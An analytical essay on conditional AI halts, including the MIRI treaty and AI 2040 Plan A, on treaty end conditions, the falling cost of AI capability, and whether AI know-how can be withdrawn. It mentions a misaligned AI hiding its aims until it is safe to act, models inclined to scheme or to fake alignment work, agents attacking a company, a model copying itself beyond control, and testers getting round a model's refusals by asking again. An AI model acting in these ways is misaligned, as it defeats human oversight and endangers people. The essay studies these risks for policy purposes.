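The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025, which tens of thousands of people signed, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and kept under control, and the public strongly supports going ahead. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a paper from MIRI, describes what such a ban could look like as a treaty. The United States and China would lead a coalition that forbids training runs above 10²⁴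 calculations, slightly fewer than many near-frontier models of 2025 had used. Runs above 10²² would need approval, and the coalition would also restrict research into better algorithms.

The halt would last until researchers had solved the critical problems of alignment, which might take decades. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, quotes more specific conditions from the MIRI proposal: an established consensus that alignment methods work, strong controls on misuse and proliferation, and a globally monitored AI project that proceeds with due caution. Somebody would have to keep monitoring that project, so AI risk would still need to be managed after the halt ended on these terms.

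Others think humanity should never develop certain levels of AI, and an agreement based on that view would need no ending clause. But people who support a treaty without an end date don't necessarily hold that view. Yudkowsky and Soares proposed a treaty of unlimited duration in 2025, yet Bostrom points out that they still seem to favor building superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay and with help from genetically engineered geniuses.

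### Slowing down until 2040

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that Daniel Kokotajlo leads, put dates on a slowdown in *AI 2040: Plan A*, which it published in July 2026. The plan is a recommendation in the form of a story. The American government makes good decisions, and everyone else behaves as they plausibly would. Without a deal, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030. Instead, events go roughly like this:

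- In 2029, the United States and China agree to slow down and to inspect each other's data centers.
- From 2030 to 2035, they raise a shared limit on AI capabilities in step, up to the level of top human experts.
- From 2035, they pause at that level and set the AIs to work on alignment, among other problems.
- In 2040, they let development continue to superintelligence.

Scott Alexander, a blogger who contributed some of the writing, describes in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) what should change before the restart. At first nobody would rely on the expert-level AIs being trustworthy. The AIs would work in sealed data centers, monitored by humans and by AIs from other companies and countries. Once researchers had made them honest enough to do alignment research without faking it, the AIs could do tens of billions of researcher-years of work, and perhaps replace today's systems with designs that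 people can prove are safe. When people were very certain that the AIs were aligned, they would give the AIs the final say over decisions such as launching nuclear missiles, but keep control of ordinary policy. From then on, aligned AIs would stop people from breaking the peace, much as Shulman's AI police would.

Alexander gives four reasons not to simply wait longer. First, agreements between rivals break down. Russia, for example, suspended its part in the nuclear arms treaty New START in 2023, and the treaty expired in 2026. Second, Plan A estimates that inspectors could find about 98.5% of existing AI chips, but a country that hid the other 1.5% might reach runaway AI progress in somewhat more than a decade. Third, training takes less and less computing power, so eventually a dangerous system will need only the kind of computer a university might own. Fourth, the risk from other dangers,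 such as engineered pandemics, adds up in the meantime. Plan A treats these pressures as a limit on how long restraint can last, while advocates of permanent management cite some of them as reasons to prepare for a struggle without end.

The planners don't expect governments to adopt Plan A. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026) reports that they give something like it a 5–20% chance of happening. Even if it does happen, Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at roughly 15%.

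### How an agreement would end

Finke looked at eight treaties on weapons, the climate and the ozone layer, and found that none states the conditions under which its work would be complete. Instead, they mostly set out how a dissatisfied member can leave. The United States used such a provision to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but many members still don't recognize its departure.

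An AI agreement could likewise end because it had achieved its purpose or because a member wanted to leave anyway. Finke wants to make the first outcome more likely, which requires the members to agree on the agreement's purpose. They might fear rogue AI, engineered pandemics, a breakdown of military deterrence or mass unemployment. Reliable alignment would largely address the fear of rogue AI but do much less about the others, so governments could sign the same limit and later disagree about whether it had achieved its purpose.

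Finke assumes that NATO countries and China have capped the computing power used in training, and that none of them can shut down another's AI, so that reputation is the main reason to comply. Any condition for raising the cap is a relaxation condition, and one that ends the agreement for good is a termination condition. Finke grades the candidates:

| Condition for relaxing the cap | Tracks the real danger | Easy to verify | Preserves sovereignty |
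|---|---|---|---|
| None stated | Medium | High | Low |
| A fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium |
| A global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low |
| Enough progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium |

"Preparedness" covers both safety research and society's ability to cope with AI. It is the only condition that tracks the danger well, but it is hard to define, so Finke would have governments impose the cap first and define the condition later. The agreement would run for five years while a new organization proposed conditions for relaxing the cap, which member states would have to accept. The conditions would cover rogue AI, misuse and catastrophic social change. If the members couldn't agree, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A member could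 also withdraw after extraordinary events with four months' notice, about as long as the fastest construction of a frontier data center has taken. That should let members stay ahead of an outsider that had just acquired enough chips to catch up.

### Whether rivals could agree that it was safe

Suppose governments would raise the cap once someone built a capable model that nobody could trick into producing harmful output. Finke describes a test in which people spent 3,000 hours attacking one system, and none of them got harmful output in every one of the ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days. Governments that had accepted the first result would have raised the cap too early.

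Testing for rogue AI is even harder. Kokotajlo warns that a capable, misaligned AI might understand its situation and hide its aims until it no longer needed to. If it did, a record of good behavior would be weak evidence of safety.

Even tests that no AI tries to fool may reveal little. In one of Bostrom's models, a system's chance of failing each test equals its chance of causing a catastrophe. If nobody changed the systems between tests, one with a 10% risk would pass five in a row 59% of the time, and one with a 20% risk would do so 33% of the time. The safer system is therefore less than twice as likely to pass all five, and it would take about 39 tests to make it a hundred times as likely to pass them all. Real tests could be more sensitive, but governments would have to know that they were.

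Rivals may also want different terms. Plan A appeals to China partly because it would give Chinese companies access to American algorithms and time to catch up. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that these are the concessions Washington is most likely to refuse, while Beijing would see a deal that preserved a decisive American lead as containment. The same conflict could return whenever the two sides discussed raising the limit, since the side catching up would gain from a few more years of caution.

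A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement imagined how Plan A might go in practice. An Indian company publishes a vague paper about a new training method, and its model seems subtly smarter. By the time an overstretched American regulator has investigated, companies elsewhere have copied the method. The models then score slightly higher on a measure of their inclination to scheme, and the president must decide whether that is worth a confrontation with other world leaders. The commenter doubted that such a system could slow algorithmic progress by more than half, and said it would be better to dismantle the factories that make advanced chips. One of the planners agreed that dismantling them might be as good as Plan A or better, but worried that a hidden project with 100,000 chips would matter much more if nobody else had strong AI.

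### What waiting costs the living

Bostrom notes that about 170,000 people die every day, and that a successful superintelligence might have saved many of them. Suppose people now have 40 years left on average and would have 1,400 if superintelligence cured aging. Launching it at once would then increase their life expectancy as long as the risk that it would kill everyone was below about 97% (1 − 40/1,400).

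That figure comes from comparing an immediate launch with no launch ever, which is the wrong comparison for a conditional halt. At the current death rate, about 620 million people, or roughly 7.5% of the world's population, would die during a ten-year pause. If an immediate launch carried a 20% risk, the pause would have to bring it below about 13.5% to improve the average person's chance of reaching the long life that a successful launch could bring. Kokotajlo thinks AIs would more likely than not turn on people under current conditions, and puts the risk of catastrophe under Plan A at about 15%. If he is right, even a calculation that ignores future generations favors the plan.

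In Bostrom's own models, the best policy is often a pause of months or a few years, beginning when the first full-strength system is ready. He expects safety research to go fastest just after that, when researchers can study the system itself, and to slow down once they have solved the easier problems. He would also let test results determine the launch date, so his policy is also a kind of conditional restraint. Much of his disagreement with Plan A is about how much safety the later years of a pause would add. If a medical breakthrough made waiting less deadly, he would accept a much longer pause.

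### If the deal breaks down

A pause can make a later failure more dangerous. Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* that Plan A creates this risk because it restrains software but lets the world's AI computing power grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase would make an intelligence explosion, in which AIs rapidly build better AIs, about five times faster. The four tenfold increases by 2040 would make it about 600 times faster, so an explosion that would otherwise have taken a year could be over in less than a day.

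On the forum LessWrong, a reader of *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* objected that more chips won't speed up an experiment that takes a week to give a result. This is a good reason to doubt the one-day figure. But even an explosion that took two months would leave governments much less time to respond than one that took a year.

The planners propose mutually assured compute destruction. The United States would put its data centers in places such as Mongolia, where China could destroy them, and China would put its own in places such as Canada. Each country's chips would also stop working without regular permission from the other. If either country cheated, both would lose the computing power they had gained since the deal.

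Davidson thinks the threat of retaliation might fail when it was needed. Nuclear deterrence succeeds when nobody fires, but here the country that was cheated would have to carry out the attack and accept the loss of its own data centers in return. If the United States cheated, retaliation would cut China's computing power from about half of America's to about a tenth, because the chips that survived in storage would be divided as they were before the deal. To prevent quick rebuilding, the two countries would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, and with them most of the physical economy. Davidson would freeze hardware first and let software improve slowly, because governments can add chips later more easily than they can bring themselves to destroy them.

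The planners called this criticism constructive in *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*. In the discussion of their announcement, they still preferred progress through more chips to progress through better algorithms, provided that the deal was reversible. Davidson accepts that relying on more chips has a large safety advantage, since developers could use big models whose written reasoning people can follow. But the deal is reversible only if the threat of destruction is believable, and he doubts that it is.

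### If the conditions are never met

Plan A allows the pause to continue indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved. Alexander would wait until 2100 for superintelligence if necessary, but he means after people have given aligned AIs control of the nuclear missiles, when he expects delay to be much less risky. If the expert-level AIs never became trustworthy, people couldn't safely give them that control, and all four of his reasons against a long wait would still apply. Governments would then need the permanent vigilance that the plan was supposed to make unnecessary.

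A treaty also has to settle what happens if its members can't agree that the conditions have been met. Under the MIRI proposal, the halt continues, so a country that benefits from the halt has a reason never to agree that they have. Under Finke's proposal, the agreement ends unless its members extend it, so a country that wants to race can reject every condition the new organization proposes. The choice between these rules depends on whether one fears a premature restart more than a halt that lasts longer than necessary.

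Bostrom fears that a brief moratorium could become permanent without anyone having chosen that, or that governments could keep renewing it. He also warns that the control apparatus needed to enforce a pause could push the world toward totalitarianism. Séb Krier, who has worked on AI policy for the British government, made a similar objection to Plan A, arguing that its inspections would catch countries that broke the deal but do little to prevent governments from abusing their new powers. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* replies that the American government can already look inside data centers and block the release of models, and that publishing the research would let everyone else see what the government sees. Publication would help people notice abuse, but for as long as the pause lasted, they would still need courts, elections or rival governments strong enough to stop it.

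## How fast dangerous AI capability becomes cheaper

A treaty among the few governments and companies that can train a dangerous model works only while they remain few. Alexander argued against waiting too long partly because such a model will eventually need only the kind of computer a university might own. Researchers' estimates differ on how quickly the computing needed for a given level of AI falls, and a 100,000-fold drop could take anywhere from three years to more than forty.

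### Followers catch up while leaders pull ahead

Training gets cheaper because chips and methods improve. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) combines the two in a formula equivalent to p = A(H(i)). A developer spends i dollars. H, which improves with better chips, converts the dollars into calculations, and A, which improves with better methods, converts the calculations into the performance p of the finished model. Training a program to label the pictures in a standard test with 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021.

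A given level of AI performance costs less each year, so more people can reach it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. They also describe a performance effect, in which a given budget buys a better model each year, so the biggest spenders reach each new capability first.

Suppose training a model with a dangerous capability would cost $10 billion today, and the cost falls tenfold a year. A company that spends $1 billion on each model reaches the capability after one year, a startup with $10 million after three, and a group with $100,000 after five. By then the company's $1 billion buys training that would have cost $100 trillion at the start. The company still has 10,000 times the group's budget and is as far ahead as ever, but the group now has the dangerous capability.

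The leading developers have also raised their spending faster than everyone else, which widens the gap. But the gap can close if they publish a model's weights or someone steals them.

### The measured rates

The most quoted figure comes from Ho and colleagues (2024), who studied language models released between 2012 and 2023 and found that the training compute needed to match a given model fell about threefold a year. A review in the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI trends, gives the 95% range as 1.5-fold to 64-fold.

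MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) covers only models from 2023 to 2025 and includes the later stages of training, which Ho and colleagues left out. For each level of capability, it fits a line through the models that reached that level with less compute than any before them, to estimate how fast the compute requirement fell. The median estimate is a 16-fold fall per year, while an average that gives more weight to the estimates the author trusted more is 60-fold. The author forecast a 20-fold fall for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

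These intervals are wide because companies often keep their training compute secret and because tests soon become too easy to distinguish new models from old ones. Many of the trend lines are therefore fitted to only a few data points, and one implied an absurd 30,000-fold fall in a year. The Epoch AI review estimates a fall of about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 50-fold, but acknowledges that this guess might be somewhat arbitrary.

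Running a finished model also gets cheaper. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) uses prices from April 2024 to late 2025 to estimate that the cost of reaching a given test score fell 5-fold to 10-fold a year. To isolate the effect of better methods, the paper looks only at open-weight models, whose sellers have little room for markups, and adjusts for falling chip prices. The remaining decline is about threefold a year. On a test of graduate-level science questions, the price of reaching the highest scores fell 31-fold a year, while the price of reaching the lowest fell only 1.7-fold. If this pattern holds, a dangerous capability will get cheaper fastest when it is new and people have had the least time to prepare for it.

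*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay from February 2026, argues that the threefold figures for training and for running measure different things, so one does not confirm the other. It attributes much of the measured gain in training to two old changes, the switch to the Transformer (the design behind today's language models) and a 2022 correction to the balance between a model's size and its training data. Both changes improve efficiency more in larger training runs. In one set of experiments, the Transformer was about 6 times as efficient as the older design in a tiny run and 26 times as efficient in a run thirty times larger. Measured efficiency therefore kept rising as companies trained bigger models, even when nobody had invented anything. The essay estimates that, apart from those two changes, better learning algorithms have improved efficiency less than tenfold since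 2018, or about 30% a year.

Much of the rest comes from better data, including distillation, in which developers train a small model on the output of a larger one. A ban that kept developers from building the larger model would also prevent them from distilling it. The fastest estimates describe how cheaply followers can match something a leader has already built, so they are little help in estimating the cost of building it first.

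One check on the essay's account is nanochat, a small model that matches OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019. GPT-2 cost roughly $43,000 to train and nanochat costs $73, a 600-fold fall in seven years, or about 2.5-fold a year, even with cheaper chips included. But GPT-2 is now a weak model, and in the data on running costs, the weakest models got cheaper most slowly.

To see how much the rate matters, suppose a dangerous model costs $1 billion to train. A 100,000-fold fall would bring the bill to $10,000, which one determined person could pay. If the compute needed falls by a factor r each year, the wait is ln(100,000)/ln(r) years:

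| Fall per year | Where the rate comes from | Years for a 100,000-fold fall |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3-fold | Learning algorithms alone, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* | 44 |
| 3-fold | Ho and colleagues | 10.5 |
| 10-fold | The guess in Epoch AI's newsletter | 5 |
| 20-fold | MIRI's forecast | 3.8 |
| 60-fold | MIRI's weighted average | 2.8 |

Cheaper chips shorten all of these waits. Pilz and colleagues cite a doubling in computing per dollar about every two years, which would cut the 10.5-year wait to 8 years. A training run of 10²⁷ calculations would shrink to 10²², the size at which the MIRI treaty would begin to require approval.

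### Whether the fall will continue

There may be a limit to how far the cost of a dangerous model can fall. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that tuning software to its hardware has a natural limit, since a chip can't run at more than 100% of its capacity. But a minimum cost helps only if it is high enough. If the minimum were $100 million, governments would have to watch perhaps a few hundred organizations, but at $10,000 they would have to watch millions of people. Nobody knows what the minimum is, and the same essay predicts that a different kind of AI will eventually replace language models and need very little compute to train, in which case a minimum cost for today's methods would offer no protection.

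Governments could also slow the fall in cost by halting research. The MIRI treaty would restrict both large training runs and work on better algorithms, and the two restrictions reinforce each other. Many ideas that look good in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers who can't run large experiments will find it harder to tell which ideas work. A halt that begins before anyone has trained the dangerous model also leaves followers with nothing to distill, whereas after a later halt they may still be able to learn from the existing model.

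If a halt cut the pace of progress in half, a threefold annual fall would become a 1.7-fold one, and the time required would double from 10.5 years to 21. That would be long enough for Plan A, which restrains development for about eleven years. It would not be enough for a ban that has to last forever, because even a slow fall eventually reaches the same level.

Enforcement also takes time to build. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites an estimate that chips that count their own calculations, so that inspectors can check them, would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to become common enough. If the compute needed for a dangerous model fell threefold a year, it would fall between 420-fold and 6,600-fold over those 5.5 to 8 years. Each year, a growing number of dangerous models would fall below any fixed limit, such as the 10²⁵ calculations above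 which European law presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk.

### How far behind the followers are

Most people who use a powerful model will never train one. They can download an open-weight model that someone else paid to train, so the lag between open-weight models and the best closed ones is the more immediate measure of access.

Since January 2026 the gap has averaged four months on Epoch AI's index of many tests. Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, came out less than six months after OpenAI's GPT-5 and scored almost as well, 148 against 150. The index's estimates suggest that Kimi K2.5 used about an eleventh of GPT-5's training compute, though the estimate for GPT-5 is rough.

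Public tests understate how far open models trail closed ones, because developers can study the tests in advance. In the spring of 2026, open models trailed by roughly four to six months on public tests but by eight to ten months on private tests, whose questions developers mostly can't see. The gap may be even wider in ordinary use, because the large companies with closed models have more customers to learn from.

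In August 2025, Epoch AI found that a single gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 could run models that matched the best in the world from 6 to 12 months earlier. Small models are especially likely to be tuned to benchmarks, so the real lag was probably somewhat longer.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the best open-weight model of June 2026 was about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months before it. In most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Open models also cost less to run. A long simulated attack cost about $85 with either of two Claude models and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model didn't get as far. It occasionally refused a task, but the testers got around this by asking again.

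These lags are much shorter than most of the waits in the table because a few companies choose to publish the models they train. If they stopped, a small group would have to steal a model or pay to train its own, and the longer waits would apply. The lag of a few months results partly from policy, so it is easier to change than the rate of algorithmic progress.

### Easy break-ins and difficult viruses

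Hacking exercises are a better guide to how much harm a model could do than benchmark scores, which are a poor one. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI recorded success in 3 of its 10 attempts. AISI then spent five months on a harder network, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke through in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

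*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra typically needed 42.6 hours and $429 to break in, while its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, needed 15.4 hours and $168. The successor's fastest run took a little over five hours and cost about $50. A skilled human team would charge far more.

The exercise was easier than a real attack in some ways. AISI had switched off the safeguards in the public versions of the models, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more access than intended at the start. Models have had less success against real products. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a test by the security company Irregular on real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the hard challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none of the elite ones.

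If open models keep trailing by four to seven months, one as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra could become available for anyone to run without safeguards between about March and June 2027. AISI cautions that its figures don't show whether open models will repeat the largest recent jumps.

The evidence so far gives less cause for alarm about biology. METR (2026) notes that by early 2025 an OpenAI model had beaten 94% of virology experts at troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether such knowledge helps beginners with laboratory work. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks for tasks that model building a virus from its genetic sequence. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use the leading AI models of the time, without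 the usual safety filters.

Of the 77 people with AI, 4 finished the three central tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). AI users did somewhat better at growing cells, with 69% succeeding compared with 55%, and they generally got further through the intermediate steps. But the models often gave them the wrong DNA sequences and materials, and both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource.

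So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is good evidence that the chatbots of mid-2025 didn't give beginners a virologist's skills in two months. It is much weaker evidence about the far more capable models of late 2026, or about what a trained biologist could do with them.

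The comparison also shows that the price of a model can be only part of the cost of causing a catastrophe. Breaking into a network can be done entirely on a computer, but building a biological virus also takes materials, equipment and people with laboratory experience, and cheaper AI doesn't lower those costs at the same rate.

### When a lead protects

Defenders also get cheaper AI, and the performance effect gives them the best models first if the developers help them. Pilz and colleagues suggest using leading models to find security flaws before weaker models can exploit them. The British government has begun testing this in its own cyber defense, as *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes.

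A few months can be a large lead. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports AISI's estimate that the length of hacking tasks models can reliably complete had been doubling every 4.7 months. At that pace, a defender four to seven months ahead can handle tasks about two to three times as long as the attacker can.

Defenders still have to use the lead time to fix flaws. Suppose that a leading model finds a serious flaw in widely used software, and that each month a fifth of the organizations still exposed install the fix. After four months, 41% would remain exposed, after seven months 21%, and after ten months 11%. Publishing open models a few months later could therefore protect many hospitals and power companies, but so could installing fixes faster.

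In software, defenders may eventually no longer need a lead over attackers. A program has a limited number of flaws, and once defenders have fixed nearly all of them, attackers gain little from cheaper AI. With weapons, a limit on how much harm is possible favors attackers instead. If a 2028 model could design the worst possible virus, a 2035 model may not design a much worse one, but by then far more people could have the 2028 model or its equivalent.

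Pilz and colleagues single out biotechnology as a field that may greatly favor the attacker. A virus only has to spread faster than people can respond, so someone releasing one doesn't have to outwit the world's best AI. A better model helps the defenders only as far as they can turn its advice into masks, vaccines and clean air in time. A lead in AI also doesn't protect against the leader's own system when that system is the danger, as it was when OpenAI's agents attacked another company.

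Pilz and colleagues want governments to watch the largest developers' models for the first signs of such capabilities and prepare ways to restrict their spread before they get cheap. The largest developers will probably find such a capability first, so their tests could give some warning. Governments may have years if the developer keeps the model secure and others have to train their own, but only a few months if a company publishes a comparable model.

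## Whether dangerous AI know-how can be forgotten or withdrawn

If people could lose the skill of building dangerous AI, a halt might shrink the danger over time as well as delay it. The usual view is that nobody can uninvent a technology. One group of prominent American defense scholars compared the discovery of nuclear weapons to the discovery of fire. *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) makes the best case against this view, using nuclear weapons as its example.

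### Forgetting how to build a bomb

MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument rests on tacit knowledge, which is skill that people have but haven't written down and perhaps couldn't. Most people who can ride a bicycle, for example, would struggle to explain how. Equations and diagrams last as long as somebody keeps a copy, but a skill passes from person to person and can die out when nobody practices it. Anyone who wanted it back would have to do something like inventing it again. MacKenzie and Spinardi thought a gap of about two generations in designing and building nuclear weapons might be long enough for those skills to be lost.

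Part of their evidence comes from the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos. Physicists understood the principle of the bomb by early 1943, and one of them warned a friend not to join because the work would be too easy. The first plan for the laboratory had room for 43 people. Less than three years later it had a technical staff of about 3,000, many of them working on practical problems such as casting explosives without cracks or bubbles.

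MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and former members of American weapons laboratories. MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, which reprints the essay, describes computer programs of up to a million lines that still left out major parts of the physics. Designers called a prediction "pretty good" if the yield came within 25% of it. One designer had tried to write a secret textbook of bomb design and given up. A newcomer needed five years to become useful, and in the late 1980s the United States had perhaps fifty to seventy good designers. Some of the interviewees had a motive to stress their own judgment, since they were fighting a ban on nuclear tests, but the few who favored a ban didn't deny that judgment mattered.

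The spread of the bomb also suggests that building one takes skill that written designs don't convey. The spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the American design, yet Soviet scientists took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. Britain took five years, even with people who had worked at Los Alamos. Iraq bought furnaces, presses and high-speed cameras from Western companies and still had no finished design by 1991. Lack of skill explains only part of these delays, because all three countries also had to produce their own plutonium or enriched uranium, which is a huge industrial task.

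MacKenzie and Spinardi qualified their conclusion. Anyone starting a new program would still know that a bomb can be built, and the nuclear power industry would preserve related skills. A crude bomb might also need much less skill than the ones governments have built. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* recounts a secret American experiment in which three young physicists, chosen because they knew nothing about nuclear weapons, set out to design one from unclassified information. They succeeded, but they didn't have to build it, and building is where most of the known programs struggled. Despite these objections, lost skill would still slow a country's rearmament, perhaps enough for others to notice it in time.

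### A lost recipe and some failed germ weapons

The United States accidentally lost much of the know-how for making Fogbank, a secret material used in some of its warheads. The plant that made it closed in the early 1990s. When the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the warheads, decided in 2000 to make more, almost all the staff who knew the process had retired or left, and the agency had few records of it, according to a 2009 report by GAO, the US government's auditor.

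Engineers rebuilt the process from the records they had, but apparently nobody had written down that an impurity in the old Fogbank mattered, and the new material was too pure. The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes* explains that the warheads depended on the impurity, so the engineers had to change the process to put it back.

Production succeeded in 2008, and the first refurbished warhead was a year late. The trouble cost $69 million: $22 million to fix production, $23 million to develop a substitute and $24 million to keep an assembly plant ready. Lost knowledge explains only part of this. GAO put much of the blame on management, and noted that the new Fogbank plant had opened about a year late. The NNSA denied having lost the recipe, but its answers, reprinted in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), conceded that the loss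 of experienced staff had made the job harder. Even so, a rich country with the old material still in its warheads needed eight years to make one ingredient again.

Governments have found biological weapons even harder to develop. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012), in *Barriers to bioweapons*, studied past programs, including the American and Soviet ones, and found that collecting the right information and experts wasn't enough. Her later book on the subject also covers Iraq, South Africa and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. According to a *Book review* of it, the main reason for the difficulty is that these organizations neither kept their tacit knowledge nor shared it well, so their people had to keep solving problems that others in the field had already solved. *Analyzing Knowledge Production in Soviet Bioweapons Development* similarly found that the skills needed at a former Soviet plant in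 Kazakhstan lay in the accumulated experience of the people who had worked on the weapons.

Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, but when it sprayed anthrax over part of Tokyo in 1993, nobody is known to have fallen ill, because it had used a strain meant for animal vaccines. It failed partly because of its materials, so this is weaker evidence about skill than the Soviet case. But secrecy probably hurt all of these programs, since people who can't talk to outsiders can't learn from them, and a hidden AI project would have the same problem.

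### What carries AI know-how

AI developers keep a larger share of their know-how in files than bomb programs, which keep much of theirs in people and factories. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) examines which developments would leave governments unable to restrain AI even if they wanted to. Barnett works at MIRI, which favors a halt.

Governments can stop new papers from being published, but nobody can recall one that thousands of people have downloaded, so research published before a halt will remain available after it. Leading companies and smaller groups are still publishing research on distributed training, which combines scattered clusters of chips to train one large model and would therefore help someone evade a limit on large data centers.

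AI researchers are the closest equivalent to the bomb designers. Barnett notes that few people can advance the most capable systems, so a government would find it hard to recruit them for a secret project without anyone noticing. Inspectors could interview them regularly, unless they moved to a country that refused inspections. But their skills would fade only partly, because the treaty proposed by Scher and Barnett's group at MIRI would leave existing AI in use and small training runs legal. That would preserve related skills, much as nuclear power preserves skills relevant to bombs. The skill most likely to disappear is getting tens of thousands of chips to work together on one model. People could also relearn AI faster than bomb design, because a failed small experiment costs little and they can try again the next day.

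*Chips and factories.* This is the part governments could most easily withdraw. A handful of factories make virtually all the advanced AI chips, using some of the most complex industrial processes, and new processes have historically taken decades to mature. If the factories closed, their workers' skills would probably fade as the Fogbank workers' did. Chips already sold are harder to withdraw. Under the treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues, nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. Smuggled chips may leave no records, and Barnett thinks their wide spread might be effectively irreversible. That seems right over a few years, but over several decades hidden chips would wear out if nobody made new ones.

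Training data is as easy to copy as papers are. Much of it came from the public internet, where anyone can collect it again. Companies privately hold some of the rest, such as records of human experts grading a model's answers. They could delete this data but would have trouble proving it, for the same reasons they can't prove they have deleted a model.

### Why nobody can prove that a model is gone

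Barnett argues that if a company agreed to delete the weights of a model that turned out to be catastrophically dangerous, rival governments would have no way to confirm that it had. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Ordinary training also produces many copies, because developers spread the model across many chips and save versions along the way.

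Inspectors might ask for tamper-proof logs of everything done during training. But someone could still recover the weights without leaving an entry in the log, such as by measuring physical signals the chips give off. The developer could do this more easily than an outside thief because it has the hardware in its own building. Watching the company from now on wouldn't help if someone had already taken a copy elsewhere. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem.

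If 100 copies of a model were stored in different places, inspectors with a 99% chance of finding each one would find them all only 37% of the time. Anyone holding a missed copy would still have the whole model and could make more copies, whereas a missed kilogram of plutonium isn't enough for a bomb.

Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. Once a dangerous model exists, governments would therefore have to monitor small clusters as well as giant data centers. Barnett thinks that if someone published the weights, it could become effectively impossible to stop people from using them. If only a small group had the weights, governments might still stop them from spreading further, though they could never be sure they had succeeded.

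The worst case is a dangerous model that can obtain computing power and copy itself to new machines without human help. Barnett cites a RAND report that considers shutting down the global internet or disabling electronics with high-altitude electromagnetic pulses. Even these measures might fail, since some data centers are shielded against such pulses.

### Skill that can be copied

The argument about tacit knowledge assumed that skill is held by people. MacKenzie and Spinardi called tacit knowledge a major barrier to putting human knowledge into intelligent machines, which was reasonable in 1995, when programmers mostly had to write such knowledge down as rules. Today's models learn from examples and from trial and error, so they can learn skills that nobody has put into words. To the extent that a model learns an AI researcher's judgment, that judgment is stored in a file that can be kept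 indefinitely and copied as easily as any other.

Barnett therefore expects controls on human researchers to work far less well once AI can automate AI research. A treaty that kept every leading researcher out of the field would achieve little if a stored model could do their work.

This doesn't carry over fully to physical skills. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who teaches at George Mason University, holds that AI doesn't remove the barrier to bioweapons, because new tools need new expertise to solve the problems they create (George Mason University, 2024). The trial by Hong and colleagues fits that view, since mid-2025 chatbots gave beginners little measurable help in the laboratory. But AI research happens almost entirely on computers, where a model can run experiments and diagnose failures itself, so it is one of the fields that tacit knowledge protects least.

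Barnett sorts the developments that could cost governments their ability to restrain AI by how hard they would be to reverse:

| Reversibility | Development |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible | More efficient algorithms; new kinds of AI, or gains from running models for longer; training a catastrophically dangerous model; releasing one; releasing an autonomous one |
| Difficult | Losing track of existing chips or of new production; distributed training; failed restrictions on research; society's dependence on AI; geopolitical changes such as a war between the United States and China |
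| Reversible | Tampering with chip monitoring; the political influence of AI companies; states' refusal of inspections; weak deterrence and enforcement |

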